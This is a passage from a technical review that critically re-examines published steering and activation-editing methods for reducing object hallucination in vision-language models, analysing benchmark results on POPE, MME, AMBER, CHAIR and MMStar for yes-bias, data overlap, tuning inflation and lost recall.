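Three methods designed to reduce object hallucination raised the Qwen models' accuracy on POPE but also made them report more absent objects, because much of the gain came from answering yes more often. The share of absent objects to which the model says yes, calculated from the published accuracy and either recall or F1, rose from 4.2% to 7.8% with VTI in Liu and colleagues' own results and from 5.3% to 12.0% with DMAS. It rose from about 1.5% to 7.5% with ASD for Qwen-VL-Chat on POPE's GQA questions, where ASD had its largest gain with greedy decoding, 8.5 points. In all three cases d′, which measures how well a model tells present objects from absent ones, stayed between 2.1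 and 2.3, so steering mostly corrected the models' excessive reluctance to say yes.

The direction may also matter less than the papers suggest. Chen and colleagues took ICT's vectors from LLaVA-1.5 and added them to Qwen-VL. Qwen-VL's accuracy on the GQA questions rose from 77.5% to 82.1%, close to the 83.3% it reached with its own vectors. They conclude that the vectors are universal, but two networks trained separately have no obvious reason to represent attention to the image along the same direction, so most of the gain may come from something else. Adding a random vector of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. Zhang and colleagues found less transfer with PTI. Exchanging its vectors between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat raised accuracy on the adversarial set by only 0.1 and 1.2 points, compared with 2.0 and 3.1 for each model's own vectors.

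### Existence and count on MME

The MME gains depend even more on the baseline. DMAS appears to raise LLaVA-1.5's count score by 33.7 points, from 124.7 to 158.3. But a single run can't produce that baseline, because scores come in steps of 1.67, so it is probably an average over several sampled runs. In a separate comparison of decoding methods, Yin and colleagues report a greedy baseline of 153.3. Steering adds 5 points over that baseline, which one corrected answer can produce. The gain was 3.3 points with beam search and 2.2 with mild sampling. ICT's count score of 160.4 is about 7 points above the greedy baseline.

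Baseline count scores differ between teams even with greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues measured a count score of 143.3 for unmodified LLaVA-1.5, 10 points below Yin and colleagues' figure. This difference is as large as VTI's whole gain on that model.

The cleanest comparison comes from the supplement to *Prefill-Time Intervention*, which has scores for VTI and PTI against the same greedy baseline on three models. The count score rose in all six cases. Since one corrected answer adds at most 5 points, the gains require at least this many corrections out of 60:

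| Model | VTI, existence | VTI, count | PTI, existence | PTI, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most of these gains could be luck. If steering changed four answers at random, all four changes would be improvements one time in 16. PTI's 20-point gain on LLaVA-1.5 is consistent with a rise from 44–48 correct answers out of 60 to 50–52. The gains on Qwen-VL-Chat are harder to attribute to luck. Scores rose in all six cases, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the results are not independent because they all come from the same 60 questions. The total score also doesn't distinguish better counting from a greater readiness to accept a stated number. A model that tends to reject every number gets one of the two questions about an image right, and a small shift towards yes could correct the other.

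Count scores rose by more points than existence scores in five of the six cases and by the same number in the sixth. This is partly because the models had little room to improve on existence, where they started at 180 to 190 out of 200. For LLaVA-1.5, PTI closed 75% of the gap to the maximum score on existence and 35% on count. For DeepSeek-VL-Chat, the figures were 50% and 21%. Qwen-VL-Chat was the only model on which both methods closed more of the gap on count than on existence.

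Existence and count scores don't always change in the same direction. VISTA, another steering method in the same comparison, raised LLaVA-1.5's existence score by 15 points but lowered its count score by 5. On each of the other two models, it lowered the existence score by 5 points but raised the count score, by 10 points on one and 5 on the other.

There is some evidence that steering can improve counting without counting examples. AMBER, one of DMAS's two calibration sources, includes questions about number. But when Yin and colleagues built the vectors from POPE instead, which contains only existence questions, LLaVA-1.5's count score was still 158.3, as it was with vectors from PhD and with a quarter of the original calibration data. That is only five points above the greedy baseline of 153.3, so all these versions may have corrected the same one to three answers. The colour score did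 depend on the calibration data, falling from 173.3 to 153.3 with the POPE vectors.

Su and colleagues report only ASD's total score across all 14 MME subtasks, which rose by 16.5 points on LLaVA-1.5 and fell by 14.4 on Qwen-VL-Chat. The main tests of ASD, ICT and PTI used models from 2023 and early 2024. Yin and colleagues also tested DMAS on two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. The combined score for existence, count, position and colour, out of 800, rose from 698.3 on both models to 718.3 on Qwen2.5-VL and 713.3 on InternVL3. Correcting four of the 240 answers would be enough for the gain on Qwen2.5-VL, and correcting three for the gain on InternVL3.

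### COCO in the calibration and test data

VTI, ASD, ICT and PTI all compute their vectors from COCO photographs, which CHAIR and the main version of POPE also use for testing. ASD at least takes its calibration images from COCO's training set and its test images from the validation set, so the images differ, but they come from the same collection with the same 80 kinds of labelled object.

ICT's calibration data overlaps much more closely with its test data. Its 1,500 calibration questions are POPE questions from the COCO random set with the answer yes, and that set contains exactly 1,500 such questions. The popular and adversarial sets reuse those 1,500 questions. Half of the questions in ICT's three COCO tests are therefore about an image and object that ICT had already used to compute its vectors.

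Chen and colleagues point to POPE's eight other subsets as evidence that ICT generalises. Averaged over the two models, F1 rose by 7.7 points on the COCO random set and by 6.1 on the others. But two of the eight use the same COCO photographs as the random set, and the three A-OKVQA subsets also use photographs from COCO. The three GQA subsets use photographs from Visual Genome, which overlaps with COCO. Chen and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, describe MME as having a significantly different distribution. Its questions are different, but Fu and colleagues took the photographs for its existence and count subtasks from COCO.

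DMAS mostly avoids this problem on POPE, since its vectors come from AMBER and SEED-Bench, though some of AMBER's images are from COCO's unlabelled test set. With DMAS, accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 67.4% to 81.9%, a much larger gain than with the other methods compared. This result doesn't test transfer, because some of the calibration data also came from AMBER.

Reusing photographs probably doesn't result in a steering vector that stores their answers, because the model gets the same vector, or one of DMAS's four, for every image. ICT's vectors from 200 examples worked almost as well as those from 1,500, with accuracies of 89.8%, 85.8% and 84.0% on the three COCO sets compared with 90.1%, 87.5% and 84.4%. LLaVA-1.5's gains on the GQA questions were also about as large as on COCO, although they include the same change in decoding. The more serious limitation is that results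 on everyday photographs of common objects tell us little about drawings, medical scans or crowded scenes. Su and colleagues saw a hint of this when they pushed in one direction only, as the gains were clearly smaller on A-OKVQA and GQA than on COCO, and the best strength was lower. They attribute the smaller gains to computing the vector with COCO's object categories.

Choosing the strength on the test questions is a separate problem. Su and colleagues compared steering strengths for ASD on POPE's COCO questions, and the best combination gave 88.0%, the same figure as in their main results. That figure is therefore a score on the same questions used to choose the strengths.

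ICT's tests also leave out counting. The supplement to *ICT* reports results on PhD for attributes, where LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and for positions, where it rose from 61.1% to 69.2%, but not for PhD's counting questions. In one published failure, the model with ICT was asked how many uncut fruits a picture showed and answered four, which was the total including cut ones.

### Vectors made from text alone

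Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took steering vectors from the text-only language models on which VLMs are built and added them to the VLMs (*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*). Their best method, mean shift, is a difference of means like the one above. For counting, they wrote 20 sentences such as "There are three apples", averaged the activations of the number words, and subtracted the average for the other words in the same sentences. The resulting vector represents number in general, not a particular count, and unlike the others it targets counting directly.

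The team's online summary of *Textual Steering Vectors* includes a simple colour demonstration. They showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a text-derived vector for "red" to the visual tokens. At a strength of 25, the model still called the image yellow-orange, at 50 it answered "orange", and at 75 "red". The example shows that text-derived vectors can change a model's answer about an image, though here they made it wrong.

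For counting, the team chose the steering layer and strength using 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a collection of visual reasoning tasks, and tested those settings on 150 others. Accuracy rose by at most 3.3 points, or five more correct answers out of 150. With the same layer and strength, Idefics3-8B's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0% on CLEVR, whose images are computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes.

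This is far too large to be chance on about 450 questions, and it can't come from shared photographs, because the vector used no images and CLEVR has no photographs. The experiment is nearly a transfer test, but the team used 50 CLEVR questions to decide whether to steer the image tokens, the text tokens or both. The result is also the best among several models, datasets and ways of computing the vector. Across all the new datasets, including those on spatial relations, mean shift raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.0 for a written instruction that the team chose from 30 candidates.

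The team suggests that the model could already count but wasn't using this ability for images. That would fit the studies that found correct counts inside models that answer wrongly, and CLEVR's clean scenes resemble the drawn shapes used in those studies. But the vector was made from number words, so it might mainly have changed how the model worded its answers. That could also explain the jump from 60% to 94%, if the scoring script had rejected the form of many unsteered answers. Comparing the raw answers before and after steering would show whether this happened. The gain on CV-Bench was small even though the team had tuned the layer and strength for it, which is a reason to expect far less than 34 points on ordinary photographs.

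## An intervention tuned on POPE and tested on AMBER

Most of the steering methods above took their calibration examples and many of their test questions from the same collection of photographs. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) separated calibration from testing more in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They chose every setting using POPE's questions about whether an object is present, then ran the same intervention on AMBER, which also asks about attributes and relations. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

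### Restoring one component at a time

Activation patching measures how much one component contributes to an answer. Liu and colleagues ran each model three ways on each question. The clean run used the ordinary photograph. The corrupt run added random noise to the visual tokens, at three times the tokens' standard deviation, which lowered accuracy to about 50%. The patched run used the same noisy tokens but replaced one component's output with its output from the clean run. Each layer has two components, its whole attention part and its whole feed-forward part, so a model with 36 layers has 72.

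If Δ is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one, then

indirect effect = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupt)

Suppose the photograph shows no lamp, and "no" scores 3 higher than "yes" in the clean run. With the noise, "no" scores 1 lower than "yes", a total drop of 4. Restoring just one component brings the two answers level, so its indirect effect is 0 − (−1) = 1, or a quarter of the drop.

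The team did this for 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial set. They then compared the questions where the model correctly said no to an absent object with those where it wrongly said yes. The paper calls the components with a larger effect on the correct answers the visual grounding pathway, and those with a larger effect on the errors the hallucination pathway. Components qualified only if the difference was larger than 0.3 standard deviations and statistically significant after a correction for testing many components. The hallucination pathway ranged from 6 components in InternVL3-8B to 30 in LLaVA-v1.6.

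The measurements don't fully support the components' names. When a model had answered wrongly, restoring a grounding component usually moved the answer towards the error. Liu and colleagues infer that a language prior has redirected these components. But a component that only passes on the answer the model is about to give would have the same effect, because the clean run on those questions ends in the wrong answer.

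The paper also describes the components in each pathway as redundant. On average, restoring a whole pathway had only 32% of the effect obtained by adding up its components' separate effects, ignoring their signs. This figure would also be low if components had opposing effects. For example, restoring two components with effects of +1 and −1 would give 0, compared with a sum of 2 when signs are ignored. In the hallucination pathways, between 25% and 63% of the separate effects were positive, so positive and negative effects probably cancelled each other to a considerable extent.

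### Fewer false yeses, and fewer correct ones

To test whether the hallucination pathway causes errors, the team multiplied the output of its components by a factor s while the model ran. They drew 500 more adversarial questions, used 100 to choose s from 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and kept the other 400 for the test. In LLaVA, halving the output of all 30 components lowered accuracy by 9 points, so they suppressed only the ten strongest, a number they also chose using the 100 questions.

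The discovery and test sets may share photographs even though they have no questions in common. POPE has six questions about each photograph, so if the team drew questions at random, about 87% of the test questions concern a photograph that also appears among the 1,000 discovery questions.

The false-yes rate in the table is the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers with yes. The last two columns follow from the published rates and accuracies if half the questions are about objects that are present.

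| Model | False-yes rate (%) | Relative reduction | Accuracy (%) | False yeses | Correct yeses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 → 4.0 | 52% | 88.2 → 87.2 | 21 → 10 | 16 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0 → 3.0 | 40% | 88.5 → 88.5 | 10 → 6 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4 → 4.4 | 76% | 84.8 → 84.6 | 46 → 11 | 36 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6 → 5.6 | 64% | 88.4 → 86.4 | 39 → 14 | 35 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5 → 9.0 | 42% | 88.0 → 87.8 | 31 → 18 | 14 |

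The percentages are based on few errors. LLaVA's 40% reduction is a drop from 10 false "yes" answers to 6, and suppressing only the top three or five components increased the count from 10 to 13.

The published rates for three of the models seem to include the questions used to choose s. Qwen3-VL's 8.4% is exactly 21 of 250 absent objects, but the 400 held-out questions include only 200 absent objects, and 8.4% of 200 is 16.8. The paper also reports 15 errors for Qwen3-VL on the held-out questions and 6 on the 100 selection questions, which add up to 21. The combined errors for Llama-3.2 (33 + 13) and InternVL3-8B (29 + 10) match their published rates in the same way. The effect is probably small, because the team chose from only four values and 80% of the questions weren't used to choose s.

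The lost correct yeses are a bigger problem. Each model lost at least as many correct yeses as false ones, which is why accuracy hardly changed. By the formulas from the POPE section, Llama-3.2's criterion rose from −0.14 to +0.54, so it became much less likely to answer yes. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes present objects from absent ones, rose from 2.1 to 2.3. Changing only the threshold until 11 false yeses remained would have lost about 59 correct yeses instead of 36, so the suppression seems to have done somewhat better than a threshold change, though chance could account for part of the difference. In InternVL3-8B, d′ fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.38, and changing only the threshold would have removed the same number of false yeses while losing about 30 correct ones instead of 35.

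### Random components and fixed directions

The choice of components matters. When Liu and colleagues scaled the same number of randomly chosen components by the same factor, the false-yes rate rose in all three models tested, with the largest rise, 7.2 points, in Llama-3.2. Setting the grounding components to zero reduced accuracy to 50% or 51% in all five models. They take this contrast as evidence that the two pathways carry different information and do not simply share a bias towards yes.

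The labels fit less well when the intervention is weaker. Halving the grounding components of InternVL3-14B removed six of its ten false "yes" answers on the 100 selection questions and raised accuracy from 87% to 89%. One would hope for this effect from suppressing the hallucination pathway, although 100 questions is a small sample.

The team also tried two methods with fixed directions. Mean-difference projection removes the direction between a component's average activation on correct answers and its average activation on errors. Inference-time intervention (ITI), developed for text-only models, trains a probe on every attention head to detect errors, then adds the probe's direction to the heads whose probes are most accurate. The table shows the change in the false-yes rate in percentage points.

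| Model | Random components | Mean-difference projection | ITI | Scaling the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −4.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | – | – | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | +7.2 | +1.0 | −7.0 | −14.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.7 | +1.5 | −11.0 | −10.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | – | – | −0.5 | −6.5 |

Scaling did better than ITI in four of the five models. But in InternVL3-8B, ITI removed slightly more false yeses and lowered accuracy by 1 point, compared with 2 for scaling, so the paper's statement that ITI was consistently weaker is not quite right. InternVL3-14B had the most accurate probes but one of the smallest responses to ITI, so evidently a direction that identifies errors does not always correct them.

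Liu and colleagues attribute the limits of fixed directions to geometry. In the hallucination components, the most important direction accounts for only 45% to 69% of the variation in what they call the hallucination signal. But they compute this signal by subtracting the average activation on correct answers from each activation on an error, so it also includes every other difference among the photographs and questions. Correct answers also vary around their average, and it would help to know whether they vary along fewer directions.

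### How much luck enters the choice of settings

ITI had more settings to choose from than scaling, with 32 combinations of strength and number of heads. In InternVL3-8B, the chosen combination raised accuracy from 87% to 92% on the 100 selection questions but lowered it by 1 point on the 400 held-out questions. The drop in false yeses was much more consistent, at 14 points on the selection questions and 11 on the held-out questions.

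Luck alone can produce a gain of 5 points on 100 questions. Suppose a team tries ten settings that leave the true accuracy at 85%, and tests each one on a separate set of 100 questions. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting will appear about 5.5 points better than it is. With 3,000 questions per setting, the standard deviation falls to 0.65 points, and the best setting will appear about 1 point better than it is.

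These figures assume independent errors, but teams normally test all their settings on the same questions, which shrinks the inflation. If the 100 questions happen to be easy, the unmodified model benefits as much as the ten settings do, so a setting can gain on the baseline only through the answers it changes. If each useless setting changes four of the 100 answers, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the standard deviation of the gain is √4 = 2 questions. The best of the ten would then beat the baseline by about 3 points on average. The average gain is lower still if the settings change the same answers or if some change none. In InternVL3-8B, six of the eight strengths tried with 12 heads gave the same counts of right and wrong answers as no intervention, so the 32 combinations amounted to far fewer separate attempts.

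This inflation affects the score on the questions used for choosing, and testing on new questions removes it. It is also small when the choice is based on many questions. ASD's developers chose the best of 36 combinations using the same POPE questions on which they reported results, but there were thousands of questions, so the choice probably raised the reported score by less than a point.

### From POPE to AMBER

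Liu and colleagues then applied the same components and scaling factors, without further tuning, to POPE's other two sets and to AMBER. The table gives the change in the false-yes rate in percentage points, with the relative reduction in brackets.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE popular | −2.5 (45%) | −1.0 (40%) | −7.0 (74%) | −6.0 (65%) | −6.5 (68%) |
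| POPE random | under 1 | under 1 | −4.0 (80%) | −2.4 (60%) | −1.0 (29%) |
| AMBER existence | −2.2 (10%) | −3.0 (15%) | −10.8 (42%) | −3.4 (15%) | under 1 |
| AMBER attributes | under 1 | +1.5 | −9.5 (23%) | −8.6 (17%) | −1.5 (3%) |
| AMBER relations | −16.5 (36%) | −2.3 (6%) | −6.5 (47%) | −15.8 (39%) | +1.0 |

POPE's three sets share their photographs, so AMBER is the real test of whether the intervention transfers. Even on AMBER's existence questions, which are the most like POPE's, the relative reductions were much smaller than on POPE's adversarial set.

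The paper concludes that the intervention transfers to relations but not to attributes. This fits Qwen3-VL, whose false yeses fell by 16.5 points on relations and barely changed on attributes, but it fits the other models less well. Llama-3.2 improved by more points on attributes than on relations. Its relative reduction was larger on relations only because it started with far fewer errors there, about 14% compared with 41%. LLaVA and InternVL3-14B hardly improved on either. AMBER's relation questions also cover only whether two objects touch.

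The intervention transferred best on Llama-3.2, which had the largest relative reduction in hallucination in every test, although InternVL3-8B also improved in all of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.2 has a more concentrated hallucination pathway because it processes the image through dedicated attention layers. But its pathway has 20 components, compared with 6 for InternVL3-8B.

The intervention cut InternVL3-14B's false yeses by 68% on POPE's popular set, the second-largest reduction on that set, but almost none of the improvement carried over to AMBER. If the team had tested only on POPE's three sets, InternVL3-14B would have looked like one of the successes.

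The AMBER test also can't show how many correct yes answers were lost to the intervention, because the team used only questions whose correct answer is no. All five models gave fewer correct yes answers on POPE, and the same shift towards no could account for much of the improvement on AMBER. Qwen3-VL's unchanged attribute score suggests that the intervention doesn't shift answers to every kind of question equally, but it may still have shifted answers to the relation questions towards no.

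These results don't show whether the intervention helps with numbers, because the paper reports one figure for all of AMBER's attribute questions. Llama-3.2's 9.5-point improvement could have come largely from number questions or not from them at all. Even a clear improvement on number questions would only mean that the model rejected more wrong numbers, and it might have rejected more right ones too. The attention heads in Rudman and colleagues' study transferred from counts to colours, but that doesn't show that components chosen using object questions would transfer to counts.

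### Building on other photographs, or on a single one

Another way to test for dependence on COCO is to build the intervention on a different dataset. *Hallucination-Aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models* (Suo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with HIRE, which computes a separate correction for each token instead of adding one fixed vector. A small network, the editor, learns from pairs of runs with the same text, one with the intact image and one with a very noisy version. One part of the editor learns what the two runs share, and another learns how they differ. A second network, the router, selects which tokens to edit.

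An editor trained on 2,000 COCO samples reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 51.3% to 30.2%. When the team retrained the editor on 2,000 Visual Genome samples that don't overlap with COCO and tested it on COCO again, the share was 30.6%. Five training runs with different random seeds gave 28.4% to 32.0%, so the 0.4-point difference is well within the variation between seeds. The share of mentioned objects that were invented was 9.7% with the COCO-trained editor and 10.5% with the one trained on Visual Genome. The second figure is outside the five runs' range of 9.1% to 9.9%, so the increase may be a small real loss.

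Suo and colleagues originally trained the router on 8,000 samples, with captions ranked by the CHAIR score itself. It is unclear whether they retrained it along with the editor, because the 2,000 Visual Genome samples match the size of the editor's training set. Whether they did probably makes little difference, since the router mainly saves computing time and HIRE scored 30.4% without it.

This is good evidence that the editor doesn't need COCO's photographs. But Visual Genome's images also show everyday scenes, and the test still uses COCO's 80 object categories. HIRE left LLaVA-1.5's total MME score practically unchanged, and the paper gives no separate count score.

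In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) went further and computed a vector from a single image. Their method, OSGA, has the model caption each image in a pool several times and picks the image whose captions vary most in their CHAIR scores. In the published example, the better caption describes two giraffes and the worse one adds an ostrich. OSGA then adds a vector to all the image tokens in one layer and adjusts it to make the better caption more probable and the worse one less probable. An extra term keeps the vector close to a reference direction, which they get by generating a new image from the model's caption and comparing it with the original.

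In LLaVA-1.5, OSGA reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 53.0% to 28.8%. It also reduced recall, the share of objects in the image that the captions mentioned, from 81.0% to 77.3%. POPE accuracy rose by 6.5 points on COCO photographs and by 6.0 and 3.2 points on the two other collections. The COCO baseline of 79.8% is again close to LLaVA-1.5's score with sampled answers, so part of these gains may come from a change in decoding.

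With OSGA, the model's MME count score rose from 155 to 165, although the vector came from captions and involved no counting questions. Just two more correct answers could produce that gain, so it doesn't show that the model counts better.

The vector comes from one image, but finding that image requires scoring a whole pool. The choice of layer and strength also matters a great deal. At high strengths, steering in layers 1 to 5 reduced hallucination, while steering in layers 10 to 22 increased it. Shi and colleagues also tried ten randomly chosen images. The resulting vectors reduced the share of captions with invented objects to 24.6% on average, about the same as the 25.8% for the selected image, but recall was only 67.4%, compared with 77.6% for the selected image. It seems that almost any image can supply a vector that makes the model mention fewer invented objects, and that choosing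 the image carefully mainly helps the model keep mentioning real ones.

### Whether probes for errors transfer

Interventions that act only when an error seems likely also need a detector that works on new data. El-Shangiti and colleagues did not settle whether their counting probes would. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this for hallucination more generally in *VIB-Probe*. They trained probes on LLaVA-1.5's answers to POPE's popular set and applied them to other tests, including M-HalDetect, in which experts have marked the false passages in longer image descriptions. A plain probe on the hidden states lost 32.4% of its performance on M-HalDetect. POPE and M-HalDetect both use COCO photographs, so new images can't be the main reason. The probe had learned to recognise wrong yes/no answers, and much of what it learned didn't apply to descriptions.

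The probe that Zhang and colleagues propose lost less performance. It reads the outputs of all the attention heads and compresses them into 256 numbers. A training penalty for keeping more information than necessary is meant to make it discard features peculiar to one dataset. Without the penalty, it did about as well as the plain probe.

Tests that mix several datasets can hide such losses. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) used probes on a model's activations to predict errors before the model had written anything. They pooled 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, including POPE, AMBER and MME, and randomly assigned 80% to training and 20% to testing. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen error than to a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance. In seven of eight models, the best probes reached about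 0.90 to 0.94.

Every benchmark appears in both the training and test sets, so this tests the probes on held-out examples but not on new benchmarks. A probe could also do fairly well by recognising the kind of question, because some kinds produce many more errors than others. For example, the models hallucinated on 46.9% of the questions about time and video, but on only 7.1% of those about recognising attributes. Within the time and video questions, the probes' average AUROC was 0.456, slightly worse than chance. The probes were better at predicting errors about objects (0.878) than about attributes (0.804) or relations (0.708).

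Evidence from text-only models is similar. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943 when probes were applied to question answering in another benchmark, and weaker results on dialogue and summaries. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging an answer. In these transfer tests the original threshold no longer fitted, so a probe could rank the answers well and still flag far too many or too few until someone reset the threshold with labelled examples from the new data.

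## A re-test of six methods: fewer errors or fewer claims

A model can hallucinate less by making fewer claims, as happened with several interventions in the last section. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, call this risk suppression. They re-tested six published methods to find out whether their lower hallucination scores reflect better use of the image.

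### How naming fewer objects improves the score

Suppose a photograph contains eight labelled objects. A caption names six of them and adds a vase and a lamp that are not there. Two of the eight objects it names are invented, so CHAIRi is 25%, and its recall, the share of labelled objects it mentions, is 75%. If the model stops a sentence earlier, after naming four real objects, both CHAIR scores fall to zero and recall falls to 50%. The CHAIR scores improve even though the model recognises objects no more accurately than before.

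CHAIRs, the share of captions with at least one invented object, is especially easy to lower by naming fewer objects. Suppose every object a model names has an independent 10% chance of being invented. A caption with ten objects then has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of containing an error, and one with six objects has a 47% chance. Going from ten objects to six lowers CHAIRs by more than a quarter, while CHAIRi, the share of named objects that are invented, stays at 10%. In practice, models invent more objects towards the end of a caption, so stopping early usually lowers CHAIRi as well.

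Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, saw the opposite change when they had a model continue captions from either a neutral opening or one with extra descriptive words but no extra objects. With the length of the continuations matched, CHAIRs rose from 20.0% after the neutral opening to 31.7% after the descriptive one, while CHAIRi barely moved (23.7% and 24.1%). One would expect this if the descriptive opening led the model to name more objects with the same reliability.

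### The six methods

Fazli and colleagues tested two methods from each of three families:

- VCD and M3ID use contrastive decoding, which penalises words that don't depend on the image.
- CAAC and AGLA aim to correct where the model looks. CAAC adjusts the attention weights on visual tokens, and AGLA combines the word scores for the full image with those for a masked copy.
- CEI and AFTER edit hidden states, so they are activation interventions of the kind described in earlier sections.

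Two members of the team, Fazli and Zhu, had also worked on CAAC and CEI.

Context Embedding Injection (CEI), as described in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026), first runs the model on the image and prompt and saves the last-layer activation at the last prompt position. While the model writes, CEI replaces the activation at a chosen layer with a weighted average of itself and the saved one. This is meant to keep the model close to its state just after it processed the image. A dynamic version varies the weight from token to token. The re-test used the tenth layer and, for LLaVA-1.5, a maximum weight of 0.25 on the saved activation.

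AFTER uses a vector built from labelled images. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AFTER*, took 500 photographs from COCO's training set and turned their labels into facts about which objects are present, how many there are, their colours and shapes, and where they are relative to each other. An existing VLM wrote these facts up as a description t. For each question q about a photograph x, the team ran the model once on the description and once on the photograph, and recorded the output z of each attention head. The general vector for a head is the average difference:

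d = average of [z(t, q) − z(x, q)]

A small network G then estimates how the best correction for a particular question differs from d. To train it, the team narrowed each description to the objects in the question, or stated that the object was absent. When the model runs, the 64 heads with the largest vectors output

z + α · (d + G(z))

with α = 7. The description contains the answers in words, and models that read it instead of the image reached an accuracy of about 93% on POPE, compared with 79% from the image. The edit is meant to move the model towards the state it is in when it reads the facts. But like other steering vectors, d also picks up every other consistent difference between the two runs, here between reading a paragraph and processing a photograph.

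### What happened to recall

The re-test used the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. The table shows CHAIRs and recall, in per cent, on 500 COCO photographs.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 / 64.7 | 46.6 / 79.6 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| VCD | 42.6 / 69.9 | 53.8 / 80.0 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 40.8 / 65.2 | 56.2 / 82.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |
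| CAAC | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.2 / 74.4 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| AGLA | 29.6 / 59.4 | 55.2 / 78.2 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
| CEI | 30.6 / 64.5 | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AFTER | 25.8 / 62.9 | 39.6 / 76.5 | 30.6 / 69.4 |

Across the seven LLaVA-NeXT rows, CHAIRs and recall have a correlation of 0.73. The equivalent AMBER measures, hallucination rate and Cover (the share of labelled objects mentioned), have a correlation of 0.70. With only seven points, both correlations fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the CHAIR correlation drops to 0.47 without VCD. The published scores for the other two models give stronger correlations on CHAIR, 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP. On AMBER, the correlation is 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.20 for InstructBLIP.

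Only CAAC and CEI reduced CHAIRs on LLaVA-NeXT without losing recall, and both lost recall on the other two models. With CEI, fewer LLaVA-NeXT captions contained an invented object, but the share of named objects that were invented (CHAIRi) rose slightly, from 9.1% to 9.8%. AFTER also reduced CHAIRs on LLaVA-NeXT while CHAIRi rose slightly, to 9.3%.

The results on LLaVA-1.5 are more favourable to CEI than the term "risk suppression" suggests. Recall fell by 14% in relative terms, and CHAIRi fell from 14.8% to 9.5%. If the number of real objects mentioned fell in line with recall, the number of invented ones fell by nearly half. A model that dropped objects at random would lose both kinds at the same rate. But CEI's captions were 15% shorter, and some of the benefit may come from leaving out the last sentence, where inventions are most common. Fazli and colleagues don't report results for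 the unmodified model's captions cut to the same length, which would show how much of the benefit comes from this. Length can't explain everything, since InstructBLIP's captions were as long with CEI as without it and still named fewer real objects.

AFTER's results on AMBER depend on who ran the test:

| Model | Test by | Hallucination rate | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Wang and colleagues | 31.6 → 20.5 | 48.9 → 48.7 |
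| LLaVA-1.5 | Fazli and colleagues | 31.3 → 30.3 | 48.7 → 51.4 |
| InstructBLIP | Wang and colleagues | 35.4 → 25.1 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| InstructBLIP | Fazli and colleagues | 38.2 → 27.6 | 54.1 → 51.9 |

On InstructBLIP, the re-test reproduced the reduction in hallucination but found a drop in Cover that the original test had not. On LLaVA-1.5, Cover went up, but the reduction in hallucination shrank from 11 points to 1, although the baselines and the two main settings were almost identical in both tests. The team acknowledges in the appendix that this result contradicts their general statement that no method reduced hallucination while increasing informativeness. They trained the network G on AMBER itself, which should have favoured AFTER on that benchmark, so the weak result on LLaVA-1.5 probably comes from a difference in implementation.

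### Wider ability on MMStar

An intervention can also damage abilities unrelated to naming objects. MMStar tests six abilities with 1,500 four-option multiple-choice questions, 250 per ability. It excludes questions that a model could answer without the image.

Accuracy on fine-grained perception fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and method, though it ought to rise if a method makes the model attend more closely to the image. Only M3ID on LLaVA-1.5 (27.2% to 31.6%) and CEI on LLaVA-NeXT (31.6% to 32.8%, or three more correct answers) gained more than one point.

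However, the losses are weak evidence that the methods do damage. The unmodified models scored between 27.2% and 31.6%, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little ability to lose. All six methods are also compared with the same run of the unmodified model. If that run included a few lucky guesses, most of the methods would appear to do harm.

Some of the larger swings in other categories may not reflect ability. AGLA lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on science and technology from 25.2% to 14.8%, far below what guessing would give. LLaVA-NeXT scored 17.6% in the same category with no intervention. One possible reason is that answers were limited to 32 tokens, so a model that began with an explanation could reach the limit before choosing an option.

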